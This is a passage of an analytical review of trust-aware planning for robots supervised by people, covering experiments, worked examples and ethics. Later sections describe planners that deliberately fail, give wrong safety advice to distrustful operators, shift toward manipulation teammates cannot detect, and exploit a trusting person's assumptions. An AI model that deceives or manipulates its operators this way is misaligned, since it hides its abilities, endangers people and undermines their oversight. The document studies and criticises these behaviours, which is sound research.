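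Online, 101 people worked with the planner and 100 with the myopic robot. Teams with the planner earned significantly more reward (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006), although the effect was moderate, at 0.4 standard deviations. People working with the planner intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In the laboratory, 20 people sat with a real robot arm and could press a button to stop it. The difference in reward was again significant (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004) and much larger, at 1.5 standard deviations. Nobody working with the planner intervened on the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71%. However, an effect size from two groups of ten is imprecise, and Chen and colleagues suggest that some online participants were not paying full attention.

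Chen and colleagues acknowledge that average trust did not differ significantly between the two conditions. They attribute this to early successes raising trust more than later ones. When someone let the myopic robot take the glass at the start, its success raised their trust enough to offset the cases in which other people stopped it. The planner's advantage was that it had already earned some trust by the time it reached for the glass. When they refitted the dynamics so that early events counted for more, the resulting policy built trust more aggressively at the beginning.

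A designer could get most of this benefit without a POMDP. If the robot never fails, a fixed instruction to do the safe jobs first would produce nearly the same behaviour as the planner. Unlike a fixed instruction, the planner can send the robot straight for the glass when the operator already trusts the robot, but this gains little when the robot is equally skilled at every job and has no time limit. The experiments show that the order of jobs matters, but not how much the robot gains by inferring trust and planning around it.

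Chen and colleagues also assume that operators take each success at face value, because people don't expect a robot to deceive them and base their trust mainly on how capable it seems. Operators who knew that the robot was saving the hard job until they trusted it might give the easy successes less weight.

### The missing comparison

The myopic robot in these experiments ignored trust, whereas a follower would have used an estimate of trust to decide what to attempt. The results therefore show that one planner did better than a robot with no model of trust, but they don't directly test whether planning beats following. Xu's drone study tested a follower, but its baseline also ignored trust, so it doesn't directly compare the two approaches either.

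No published experiment appears to compare a trust planner with a trust follower on the same task. The search-and-rescue study by Li and Zhang comes closest, but its baseline robots followed a single, old measurement of trust, and the robots that outperformed them repaired trust by rule, without forecasting the effects of each action.

A proper test would compare a robot that follows operator trust with one that plans to manage it, giving both the same trust estimator, skills and jobs. It would include a third robot with a fixed order of work as a baseline, and it would need some operators whose initial trust was too high and some whose initial trust was too low. Until someone runs this test, the choice between the two designs rests on arguments, simulations and indirect evidence from studies with other baselines.

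### Doing what the supervisor expects

Planning should matter more when a robot and its supervisor work together repeatedly, because trust built early has more time to be useful. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2021) studies a robot that performs a series of tasks while a supervisor decides each time whether to watch. The supervisor's picture of the task is out of date. If their map shows an open corridor where the robot knows there is rubble, the robot's best route will look like a mistake, and they may stop it.

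The robot can follow an "explicable" plan, which is the one the supervisor expects, or its own optimal plan, which has a lower execution cost but looks wrong to the supervisor. Zahedi and Sreedharan divide trust into four levels, and the supervisor is less likely to watch at higher levels. An explicable plan raises trust by one level. The optimal plan also raises trust if the supervisor isn't watching, because the supervisor sees only that the job got done. If the supervisor is watching, trust stays the same or falls, depending on how strange the plan looks. The robot incurs the full execution cost of any plan it completes, and a penalty if the supervisor stops it before it reaches the goal.

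Under most settings, the solution used explicable plans, which match what the supervisor expects, at the two lower levels of trust and optimal plans at the two higher ones. In a simulated Mars rover task, the rover switched to optimal plans only at the highest level. Its expected long-run cost was 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always did what the supervisor expected.

Zahedi and Sreedharan then recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. Participants who chose not to watch the robot could earn extra points by labelling images, but lost points if it failed. The study compared the planned policy with robots that always chose the explicable plan, always chose the optimal plan, or picked between them at random. In the last round, trust averaged 0.74 out of 1 with the planned policy, 0.55 with the random robot (p = 0.032) and 0.39 with the always-optimal robot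 (p = 0.0008). The always-explicable robot gained trust faster than the planned policy, but its total cost averaged 3,170, compared with 156 for the planned policy.

These figures need some caution. The size of the saving depends heavily on the penalties for crossing or clearing rubble, which are part of the cost and which the designers set at between 4 and 245. The standard deviation for the always-explicable group is 4,045, which does not fit the reported t-statistic of 9.63 in groups this small, so one of the figures is probably wrong. The analysis also left out everyone who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer. The degrees of freedom in the reported tests imply that this removed between a quarter and a third of the people in each comparison. Since the robots were supposed to change how often people watched, this filter could have distorted the comparison.

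The robot in this study did not have to infer trust either. People filled in a questionnaire after each round, and the software looked up the plan for the level of trust they reported. Someone designing a robot to follow trust might well have written the same table by hand, with the robot doing what people expect until they trust it and then doing what works best. The planner adds a calculation of the trust level at which to switch.

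That calculation also depends on the chance of being watched. The rover takes its surprising route at the highest level of trust because the supervisor is then unlikely to see it. This does no harm if the route is better, and Zahedi and Sreedharan assume throughout that the robot's map is correct. They say that if the map might be wrong, the designers should include a small chance that the robot fails when nobody is watching, with a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust. The planner may then do better by stopping short of complete trust. This safeguard works only if the designers accept that the robot may be wrong and set the penalty high enough.

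### Asking for help at the right time

A robot can also affect trust by asking for help with a hard task. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) presents a planner for a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. On each trial the robot either tries to pick up the object or asks the supervisor to do it with a joystick. If it tries, the supervisor may interrupt. The team gains 3 points for a success, loses 4 for a failure, gains 1 for a request for help and gets nothing for an interruption. The robot succeeds 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% with hard ones, which have something in the way.

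Thirty-three people supplied usable data for the model, in which trust is either high or low. The model inferred trust from behaviour alone, and its estimates rose with people's own ratings. With hard objects, a supervisor with high trust let the robot proceed 94% of the time, while one with low trust did so only 43% of the time. Successes with easy objects did not restore low trust, but a success with a hard object restored it 64% of the time. This conflicts with the strategy of clearing the bottles first, which depends on easy successes building trust.

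Mangalindan and colleagues also report that asking for help with a hard object restored low trust 13% of the time, perhaps because it made the robot look careful. But they give an uncertainty of 17 percentage points for that estimate, so the true effect could be zero.

The planner never asks for help with easy objects. With hard ones, it asks unless it estimates at least a 73% chance that trust is high. Mangalindan and colleagues tested it against a robot that ignored trust, which by their figures should never ask for help. Eighteen people each worked with both. The median score was 84 with the planner and 69 with the other robot (p = 0.0007). Trust survey scores were also higher after working with the planner (50.7 against 44.9, p = 0.034).

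A short calculation shows where the 73% comes from. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. Allowing for interruptions, an attempt is worth about 1.18 with a high-trust supervisor and 0.54 with a low-trust one, while asking always earns 1. If $b$ is the probability that trust is high, an attempt pays better when

$$1.175\,b + 0.5375\,(1 - b) > 1$$

which means when $b$ is above about 0.725. This is the planner's threshold almost exactly, and the calculation looks only at the present trial. Planning ahead changed almost nothing, because near that level of belief the estimated effects of asking and attempting on later trust are nearly the same.

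In this task, then, a myopic follower with the same estimate of trust would have behaved almost exactly like the planner. The experiment supports using an estimate of trust over ignoring it, which favours the follower as much as the planner. The robot also defers to the supervisor's doubts by asking for help when trust is low. An uninterrupted attempt is worth more than a request for help, so each time the robot asks for this reason, the team makes less use of the robot's ability in order to avoid an argument over the controls.

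The improvement was also surprisingly large. In the first experiment's data, never asking for help earned about 1.02 points per hard object, and no policy in the model can average more than 1.18. The model therefore predicts a gain of at most about 3 points over the 20 hard objects in a session, but the observed gain was 15. Chance may account for part of the rest, or people may have reacted to requests for help in ways the model leaves out.

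The supervisor in that experiment had nothing else to do. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) gave the supervisor a second job, keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. The robot planned five trials ahead using estimates of the supervisor's trust and of their engagement in the second job. With hard objects, it asked for help unless engagement and trust were both high. The median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked, and there were 16 interruptions instead of 23. Only five people took part in this evaluation, so it shows little more than that the method runs.

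### Asking for help without a model of trust

A robot may not need to estimate trust to know when to ask for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an exploring robot to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much a human intervention would help. Their policy, which has no variable for what the operator thinks of the robot, learned from 134 recorded episodes in a simulator, with rewards for exploring new ground and for requests that led to progress. It tends to ask when the robot is unlikely to get unstuck by itself and the operator's help is likely to work.

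Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while checking the objects it had detected. Each did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts triggered by simple rules such as a lack of movement for 12 seconds, and one with the learned policy.

| | No alerts | Simple rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
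| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to helpful intervention | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy explored significantly more ground than either alternative and lowered people's workload. Trust did not differ significantly (p = 0.33). In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the team also did better without any measurable rise in average trust.

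The two help-seeking policies solve different problems. Mangalindan and colleagues assume the supervisor's help is equally good every time, and their robot asks for it mainly to avoid being interrupted by someone who doubts it. Jiang and colleagues allow for help that doesn't work, and their participants struggled more with divided attention than with doubt. Some said the alerts were most useful when they were busy with their other task. A policy based on the usefulness of help suits an operator who is glad to be left alone. It may do less well with an operator who keeps taking over, because it doesn't model why they do so. Nobody has tested the two approaches on the same task, so it is unknown how much a robot that already predicts the usefulness of help would gain from also modeling trust.

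### Trust as a requirement

Chen and colleagues' robot plans for trust only as a means to the team's reward, but other planners make trust part of the goal. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a formal language in which a designer can write requirements for a whole journey. In its example, a self-driving car must visit three junctions in order, never let the driver's trust fall below 2 on a seven-point scale, and arrive with at least a 50% probability that trust is 6 or more. The planner chooses the route most likely to meet all the requirements.

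Yu and colleagues tested two such specifications with 21 people in a driving simulator. The planned routes met the requirements 85% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the shortest routes, and average trust was 4.60 compared with 4.39. They report no significance test for either difference. They also noticed that trust was hard to rebuild after it had stayed low for a long time, which supports acting early.

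The desired level of trust is easier to inspect when it is written into the specification than when it is implicit in a reward table. But whether a car meets a requirement that trust be at least 6 does not depend on whether it deserves that trust. The roads in the study contained pedestrians, obstacles and oncoming trucks. A car that handled trucks badly could meet the requirement by choosing roads without them, and the driver would trust it without having seen its weakness. A planner that maximises team reward would avoid trucks to raise trust only if the extra trust improved the result.

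The difference between the two goals grows when a robot can influence trust by talking. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) models how 16 people reacted after a hospital delivery robot failed and gave a reason. High trust stayed high 88% of the time if the robot denied responsibility, 83% after a short explanation, 74% after a long one and 67% after an apology with a promise. Only the long explanation and, to a much smaller extent, the apology restored low trust. The model is meant to support policies that adjust trust in real time, but the paper advises against denial when the robot was at fault.

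Nothing in these estimates would make a planner follow that advice. If its goal were high trust, it would deny responsibility whenever trust was high. If its goal were team reward, it would apologise instead, because an apology loses the most trust and the operators were better off not trusting the robot. A successful delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and the robot succeeded three times in four, so sending it was worth 12.5 points on average, compared with 30 for delivering by hand. The planner's choice would not depend on whether the message was true in either case.

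## When a planner lowers trust on purpose

Most of the planners described so far tried to raise the operator's trust, but one that maximises the team's reward may lower it if that improves the expected result. For example, if an operator is likely to let the robot attempt a job that it will probably botch, the best plan may be to make the operator doubt the robot. Researchers have computed such plans in simulation. One robot drops things deliberately, and another gives advice that it expects to be wrong. Both look like manipulation, but people define that word differently.

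### What counts as manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The paper focuses on manipulation that a system learns without its designers intending it, so the list fits a planner well.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward. Carroll and colleagues make this precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph of how a system's actions affect the world and its reward. The system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if a path in the graph leads from its actions, through that variable, to its reward. Every trust planner has such an incentive over the operator's trust. The incentive alone isn't manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it, and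 acting on it can be harmless, as when the robot in Case A clears the bottle first.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They add that this implies nothing about the system's mind and does not excuse its designers. They discuss a test that Ashton, a co-author, modelled on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. This is easy to check in a trust planner, because its designers have written down its forecast of trust as a trust dynamics model, but hard to check in a language model, whose picture of the world is implicit.

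Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour or beliefs. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which people know about and agree to, and from coercion, which they know about but don't agree to. It remains unclear how much a person has to be unaware of for influence to count as manipulation. An operator might know that a robot estimates their trust but not that it acts to change that trust.

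Harm is the most contested of the four. One definition that Carroll and colleagues cite counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it, so whether an action is harmful depends on what would have happened otherwise. They also point out that some influence benefits people but still bypasses their judgement, as when an official changes the default answer on a form. Some researchers avoid the problem by classing all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more, even though people use it in order to influence students.

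### Deceiving people for their own good

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as manipulation that works by producing false beliefs. Some roboticists defend it when it helps the person deceived. In *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, Shim and Arkin (2016) borrow a distinction from psychology between self-oriented deception, which benefits the deceiver, and other-oriented deception, which benefits the deceived. They want to limit social robots to the other-oriented kind. Their examples from human life include placebos and a fake bus stop outside a German nursing home, which protects patients with Alzheimer's disease who wander off to catch a bus home.

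Shim and Arkin tested the idea on 34 older people, who sorted pills into weekly boxes while answering ten memory questions. A small humanoid robot, or in another round a screen, reacted to each answer. Half the participants got honest reactions, while the other half got some cheerful reactions to wrong answers once they had made several mistakes. The deceived group reported significantly less frustration and less effort, but averaged 5.3 correct answers against 6.6 for the others, a difference that was not significant. Shim and Arkin suggest that the deception made people more engaged, but it is at least as likely that people who believed they were doing well tried less hard.

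On average, the participants were close to neutral on the ethics. On a five-point scale, they gave 3.24 to the statement that a robot may misrepresent information if this helps people, and 3.0 to the statement that it should always be honest. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018) describes the philosophical disagreement. Kant considered lying simply wrong, whereas a consequentialist might approve of a robot that lies to calm a panicking person during a rescue.

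Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. A robot may mislead people about the outside world, suggest an ability it lacks, or conceal an ability it has. Danaher calls the third kind "hidden state deception" and finds it the most worrying. The usual example is a robot that looks away while a concealed camera keeps recording. A robot that can carry bottles but drops one on purpose also conceals an ability, though for a very different reason.

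As a rule of thumb, Danaher accepts hidden state deception if it serves a greater good. The rule is stricter where robot and user have a "thick" relationship, with a shared history and something like friendship, because deceiving the user then amounts to betrayal. An autonomous car or a robot barista has only a "thin" relationship with its users. The same is probably true of most supervised robots, though Danaher adds that professional roles such as a lawyer's also carry duties of loyalty, and that robots might come to fill such roles. Danaher also asks whose motives a robot's signals serve. A trust planner's signals serve the motives of whoever wrote its reward table, who may not be the operator.

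### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause somebody significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

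The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. An amending regulation of July 2026 added two more bans to Article 5, on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) confirms that the article's other bans were already in force. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for breaking the new bans at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the ban on manipulation. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so some of the robots in this field are exempt.

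The harm threshold matters most for a trust planner. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether manipulation has to be harmful, but this article of the Act does not prohibit deception that harms nobody.

### A robot that drops bottles

In the human experiments with the trust-POMDP, the robot always succeeded. Chen and colleagues then computed what the planner would do if the robot dropped the wine glass nine times in ten. The planner had the robot reach for the glass first. Operators usually trust a robot least at the start, so they are most likely to step in and take the glass away then. The order of the jobs alone limited the damage, without any deception.

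Chen and colleagues then gave the robot the option to fail on purpose with any object. They also cut the reward for clearing a bottle from 1 to 0.3, so the robot would lose less by dropping one. The new plan starts with the can of fish to test the operator's trust. The can is a better test than a bottle because even a wary operator tends to let the robot try a bottle. If the operator takes the can, the robot infers that trust is already low and goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the operator lets it clear the can, the robot infers that trust is high and deliberately drops the bottles. By the time the robot reaches for the glass, the operator is likely to step in.

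Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy earned −1.36 points on average, against −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. The result supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that maximising trust can be bad for the team. The trust-maximising policy starts with the glass because the operator will probably intervene at that point, before seeing the robot fail, and because a failure reduces trust less when trust is already low. This hides the robot's main weakness from the operator, as a car would if it met a trust requirement by avoiding trucks.

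Nobody has tested the staged failures on people. Chen and colleagues computed the policy from their model, which they built on data from online participants who had no reason to suspect that a failure might be deliberate.

Neither score is good. If the robot had cleared the bottles and the can, which it could do reliably, and left the glass to the operator, the team could not have scored below zero. An object scores at least zero when the robot succeeds with it or the operator takes it. With a willing operator, the total would have been 2.9. The planner could not choose this because the task required the robot to reach for one of the remaining objects at every step until the table was clear. The arm also could not speak to warn the operator, which is the reason Chen and colleagues give for making it fail on purpose.

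### Case B with a handover

The worked example shows that the missing option matters a great deal. In Case B, an attempt on the glass has an average reward of −7.8. The robot gains no reward by dropping the bottle, but the drop lowers the operator's trust, so the operator allows the attempt three times in ten instead of nine.

| Robot's plan | Bottle | Glass | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the bottle, then reach for the glass | 1 | 0.9 × (−7.8) = −7.02 | −6.02 |
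| Drop the bottle, then reach for the glass | 0 | 0.3 × (−7.8) = −2.34 | −2.34 |
| Clear the bottle, then hand over the glass | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The staged failure saves 3.68 points compared with acting normally, so a planner limited to the first two rows would choose it. Handover does better than either because it keeps the point for the bottle and removes the remaining 30% chance that the operator lets the robot go ahead.

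A short calculation gives the range in which a staged failure makes sense. If an attempt on the glass is worth $v$ on average, dropping the bottle beats clearing it when

$$0.3\,v > 1 + 0.9\,v$$

which means when $v$ is below about −1.67. Under these rewards, that happens if the robot succeeds with the glass less than 61% of the time. Between 61% and 75%, the robot still isn't good enough for the glass, but dropping the bottle would cost more than it saved.

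If the robot can hand over the glass, dropping the bottle is never the best plan. When $v$ is negative, handing over the glass earns 1, which is more than $0.3v$. When $v$ is positive, clearing the bottle and then trying the glass is better. So the staged failure is the best plan only for a robot that can neither speak nor decline a job. Few robots are that limited, and adding a warning light to this one would cost less than letting it drop bottles.

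### Advice for people who do the opposite

Guo and colleagues found that low trust can also arise from the trust-behaviour model. In their simulation, a robot and its operator search 15 sites for threats. The robot enters each site first, scans it, and advises the operator whether to put on heavy protective gear. Wearing the gear takes time, and going without it risks injury. With the weights that Guo and colleagues chose, the costs are as follows.

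| | Threat present | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Operator wears gear | 61 | 50 |
| Operator goes without | 110 | 6 |

They represent trust as a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Here $\alpha$ is a running total of good experience with the robot and $\beta$ a running total of bad experience, and average trust is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

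$\alpha$ grows by 10 each time the robot's advice turns out right, and $\beta$ grows by 20 each time it turns out wrong. An operator who starts with $\alpha = 50$ and $\beta = 100$ has an average trust of 0.33. One correct recommendation raises it to 0.375, and one wrong recommendation lowers it to 0.29. As $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow, each new experience changes the average less, so modeled trust settles over time.

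The operator follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compare two assumptions about what the operator does otherwise. In the disuse model, which most earlier work assumed, the operator ignores the robot and relies on their own judgement, informed by a less accurate intelligence report from before the mission. In the reverse psychology model, the operator does the opposite of what the robot advises. Psychologists have reported such behaviour between people, and Guo and colleagues wanted to know how a robot would act if it expected this from its operator.

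Suppose the robot is certain that a site contains a threat, and a contrarian operator's trust is at one third. If the robot advises wearing the gear, the operator wears it one time in three, and the expected loss is 61/3 + 2 × 110/3, or about 93.7 points. If it advises against the gear, the operator wears it two times in three, and the expected loss falls to 77.3, so the bad advice immediately saves 16.3 points.

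Deliberately bad advice also makes the next piece of bad advice work better. The operator finds the threat, concludes that the robot was wrong and trusts it less, which makes them more likely to do the opposite of what it recommends at the next site. With a contrarian operator, a trust of 0.1 is as useful to the robot as a trust of 0.9, because in both cases it can predict what the operator will do. Its advice is useless only when trust is 0.5, because the operator is then equally likely to follow it or do the opposite.

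The planner is slightly biased toward distrust because a failure counts twice as much as a success. Starting from $\alpha = \beta = 75$, a correct recommendation raises trust from 0.50 to 0.53, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.44, almost twice as far from the midpoint, where trust is useless to the planner. Guo and colleagues found that the planner gave bad advice even to operators whose trust was slightly above 0.5. The bias disappeared at the final site, where later trust no longer mattered.

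None of this happens under the disuse model, where bad advice misleads the operator one time in three and otherwise has no effect. In the same example, bad advice therefore loses 16.3 points instead of saving them. The manipulation comes entirely from an assumption about how distrustful people behave, which the study set in its simulation rather than measuring in operators.

The assumption has large consequences in either direction. The table gives average results over 10,000 simulated missions for a robot with accurate sensors and an operator whose trust starts at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

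| The robot assumes that a distrustful operator | A distrustful operator really | Team score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| does the opposite | does the opposite | −768 | 0.22 |
| does the opposite | uses own judgement | −809 | 0.22 |
| uses own judgement | does the opposite | −878 | 0.48 |
| uses own judgement | uses own judgement | −711 | 0.48 |

Misleading the operator raises the score by 110 points if the operator is a contrarian and lowers it by 98 if not. A designer who cared only about the score should therefore choose the misleading robot once the chance that the operator is a contrarian exceeds 47%. More accurate sensors don't protect the team from a wrong guess. When the robot wrongly expected a contrarian, the average score was −803 with poor sensors and −809 with good ones, presumably because better sensors make the robot's misleading advice more reliably wrong.

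### Paying the robot to gain trust

Guo and colleagues put "manipulate" in quotation marks but regard the behaviour as a fault, since in the long run the operator may stop using the robot. Their remedy is a bonus for gaining trust. At site $k$ the robot earns an extra

$$\lambda(k) = \frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}}$$

whenever its recommendation matches what the operator finds. The bonus is worth 30.2 points at the first site, 14.6 at the third and 0.04 at the last. At the first site this easily outweighs the 16.3 points to be had from bad advice in the example above.

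In simulation, the bonus made the robot give honest advice in most situations, as long as several sites remained. The bad advice returned at the last site because the bonus had almost vanished. With contrarian operators whose trust started at 0.33, the bonus lowered the team's score from −768 to −833 but raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35. With operators who used their own judgement, it improved the score from −809 to −763. The correction is only partial, since trust ended roughly where it had started, well short of the 0.48 reached by a robot that never expected contrarians.

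The bonus also rewards the robot for advice that turns out to match the facts, which is not always the best advice. Suppose the penalty for an injury were 1,000 points instead of 100, and the chance of a threat at the first site were 6%. The team would lose about 51 points on average if the operator wore the gear and about 66 if not, so the robot should recommend the gear. But the advice to go without it would look right 94% of the time, and the expected bonus is 26.6 points higher for that advice. A robot that considered only the present site, with an operator who always followed its advice, would therefore recommend going in without the gear.

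The trust-gain bonus used to remedy bad advice also has no upper limit, so it works against a planner that has a good reason to lower trust. In Case B, a bonus of more than 3.68 points for clearing the bottle would make the robot clear it instead of dropping it on purpose to correct the operator's over-trust. The robot would then reach for the glass in front of an operator who still trusts it too much, taking the team back to −6.02.

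### Rewarding trust in a game of bluff

Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, took the idea further with a simulated version of the card game Cheat. An opponent lays cards face down and announces what they are, perhaps falsely. A human player decides whether to challenge, with advice from a robot teammate. The robot can see whether the opponent is cheating, but the human doesn't know it can. The human's trust follows a beta model like Guo and colleagues', and when trust is low, the human tends to do the opposite of what the robot advises.

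Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 8,000 recorded games to train three robots that differed only in their rewards. One was rewarded only for the team's results, and another also received a constant reward for the teammate's trust. The third, ToP-ToM (short for "trust-aware robot policy with theory of mind"), received the trust reward only while trust was below one half. One sentence in the paper reverses this rule, but the formula and the discussion of the results match the version given here.

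The table shows how often each robot successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful teammate, and how often teammates with low trust decided correctly.

| Robot's reward | Reverse psychology while the opponent cheated | Reverse psychology while the opponent was honest | Right calls at low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's results only | 3,484 | 454 | 73% |
| Results, and trust at all times | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% |
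| Results, and trust only when it is low (ToP-ToM) | 192 | 1,468 | 42% |

The ToP-ToM robot used reverse psychology less than half as often as the robot trained on results alone. Yu and colleagues consider it the best balance between trust and performance. But when trust was low, its teammates made the right call less often than with random advice, which led to the right call 53% of the time.

The two middle columns are more troubling. Trust in this game changes only after a challenge, because that is the only time the cards are turned face up. If the opponent is cheating and the robot tricks its teammate into challenging, the cards reveal that the robot's advice was wrong. If the opponent is honest and the robot tricks its teammate into letting the move pass, the cards stay face down and the teammate never finds out. The rewards for trust nearly eliminated the tricks that the teammate could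 discover, while the undetectable ones more than tripled. Yu and colleagues present this as the intelligent choice because it helps the team without endangering trust.

The teammate's trust depends on what the teammate sees, so a robot rewarded for trust loses no reward when its deception goes unnoticed. By Carroll and colleagues' criteria, adding this reward made the robot's manipulation rarer and more covert. Yu and colleagues plan to test the robot with real people, who might compare its advice with the outcome after a game, which the simulated teammate cannot do.

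### Does the good result excuse it?

The staged failure is the easiest case to defend. The operator in Case B is about to let a clumsy robot carry a wine glass. The robot drops a bottle on purpose, which does little damage, and the operator steps in, so the glass doesn't break. The operator's trust ends up closer to the level the robot's ability warrants, and the robot gains nothing by harming the operator. Shim and Arkin would presumably call this other-oriented deception.

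This case clearly meets some of Carroll and colleagues' criteria. The planner has an incentive to lower trust, and the staged failure meets all of Ashton's conditions for intent. The robot could have cleared the bottle, it can see whether the operator later takes the glass, its model predicts that a dropped bottle makes the operator more likely to do so, and the team's reward goes up as a result. Chen and colleagues write that such behaviour emerges "without explicit manual robot programming". That is true of when and why the robot fails, but they had added deliberate failure to its list of actions, so they share the intent.

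Covertness is harder to defend, because the staged failure works only if the operator takes it for an accident. An operator who realises that the robot dropped the bottle on purpose also learns that it can handle bottles. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a harmless setting. A robot arm repeatedly snatched an imitation ice cream away from people before handing it over, as Turkish ice cream vendors do. The 90 people included in the analysis enjoyed this more than a plain handover and rated the robot as more competent, but they trusted it less and felt less safe.

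A designer could tell operators in advance that the robot sometimes fails on purpose. If they agreed, this would count as persuasion rather than manipulation under Carroll and colleagues' distinction. But an operator who knew the rule would read a dropped bottle as a warning to keep the robot away from the glass, so the robot would in effect be dropping the bottle just to send that warning.

Whether the staged failure harms the operator depends on the comparison. It leaves the team 3.68 points better off than if the robot acted normally, but 3.34 points worse off than if the robot handed over the glass. The designers ruled out handover, and the defence holds only under that restriction.

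The staged failure only partly corrects the operator's trust. The operator becomes more cautious about the glass, as they should, but also comes to doubt the robot's grip on bottles, which is faultless. Chen and colleagues' model cannot represent this mistake because it treats trust as a single number, a limitation they acknowledge. If the operator then cleared four bottles that the robot could have managed, the team would lose more than the staged failure saved.

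A planner may also misjudge the robot's abilities. Suppose the robot in Case B would never drop the glass, but its software puts the failure rate at 90%. Deliberately dropping the bottle then earns the team 0.9 points on average, compared with 3.7 for acting normally. An operator watching genuine attempts could notice the error and override the robot's estimate, but a staged failure would make that estimate look correct.

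There is little evidence on how people react when a robot damages their trust on purpose. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) had people play a guessing game with a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden experimenter. Partway through, the robot became mean or started playing against its teammate, and later it apologised. Among the 14 people whose sessions they could analyse, overall trust fell and then recovered. The fall was significant for moral trust (p = 0.003) but not for trust in the robot's performance (p = 0.07). The robot was unkind rather than clumsy, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a dropped bottle. It does suggest that operators who discovered a robot had lowered their trust on purpose might lose faith in its honesty, which no trust planner described here models.

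Giving contrarians bad advice is much harder to excuse. The robot in Guo and colleagues' simulation knows more than the operator, and its plan drives trust further below the level its sensors warrant. The operator benefits only if they really are a contrarian. Even a contrarian with a trust of 0.22 follows the advice about one time in five, and an operator who believes the robot when it advises against the gear at a dangerous site gets hurt.

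The European ban would probably treat the two robots differently too. Dropping a sealed bottle to save a wine glass is purposeful deception, but it causes no significant harm. Telling someone to enter a dangerous building without protection could well meet the ban's threshold for harm, because anyone who follows the advice is likely to be injured. The designers could hardly rely on the operator's habit of ignoring it.

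## When the robot's goal differs from the person's

Except for those with a bonus for trust, the planners described so far maximised a score they shared with the operator. They might drop bottles or give bad advice, but if their models were right, these actions benefited the operator. That benefit is no longer assured when the robot's reward differs from the person's, because the same kind of planning can then raise the robot's score and leave the person worse off.

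### One plate instead of four

People tend to assume that a robot is simply trying to do its job. If they send it for two plates and it comes back with one, they conclude that it has trouble carrying two. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, worked out what a robot would do if it planned around this habit. They call a person with the habit "trusting", which is narrower than operator trust because it concerns only whether the robot's actions are sincere.

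In their example, a robot and a person lay a table in two trips. Only one of them can carry plates on each trip, up to two at a time. Both score 1 point for every plate that reaches the table, whoever brought it. Carrying $u$ plates on one trip incurs a penalty of $\theta u^2$, where $\theta$ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The robot's planner has both values of $\theta$, while the person knows only their own.

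A trip with $u$ plates is worth $u - \theta u^2$ to whoever carries them. Two plates are worth more than one if $\theta$ is below 1/3, and one is worth more than none if $\theta$ is below 1. Both the robot and the person could therefore sensibly carry two, and Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does the job in that case. If the person knows the robot's $\theta$, the robot carries all four plates and scores 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, while the person scores 4.

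Now suppose the person is trusting and doesn't know the robot's costs. The robot brings one plate on the first trip. A sincere robot would do this only if its $\theta$ were between 1/3 and 1, so the person concludes that it finds plates a burden, and carries two on the second trip. Three plates reach the table. The robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the person scores 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot has gained 0.4 points, the person has lost 2, and the table is a plate short. If the person had carried nothing and the robot had brought two plates on the second trip, as its real costs justify, the person would have scored 3.

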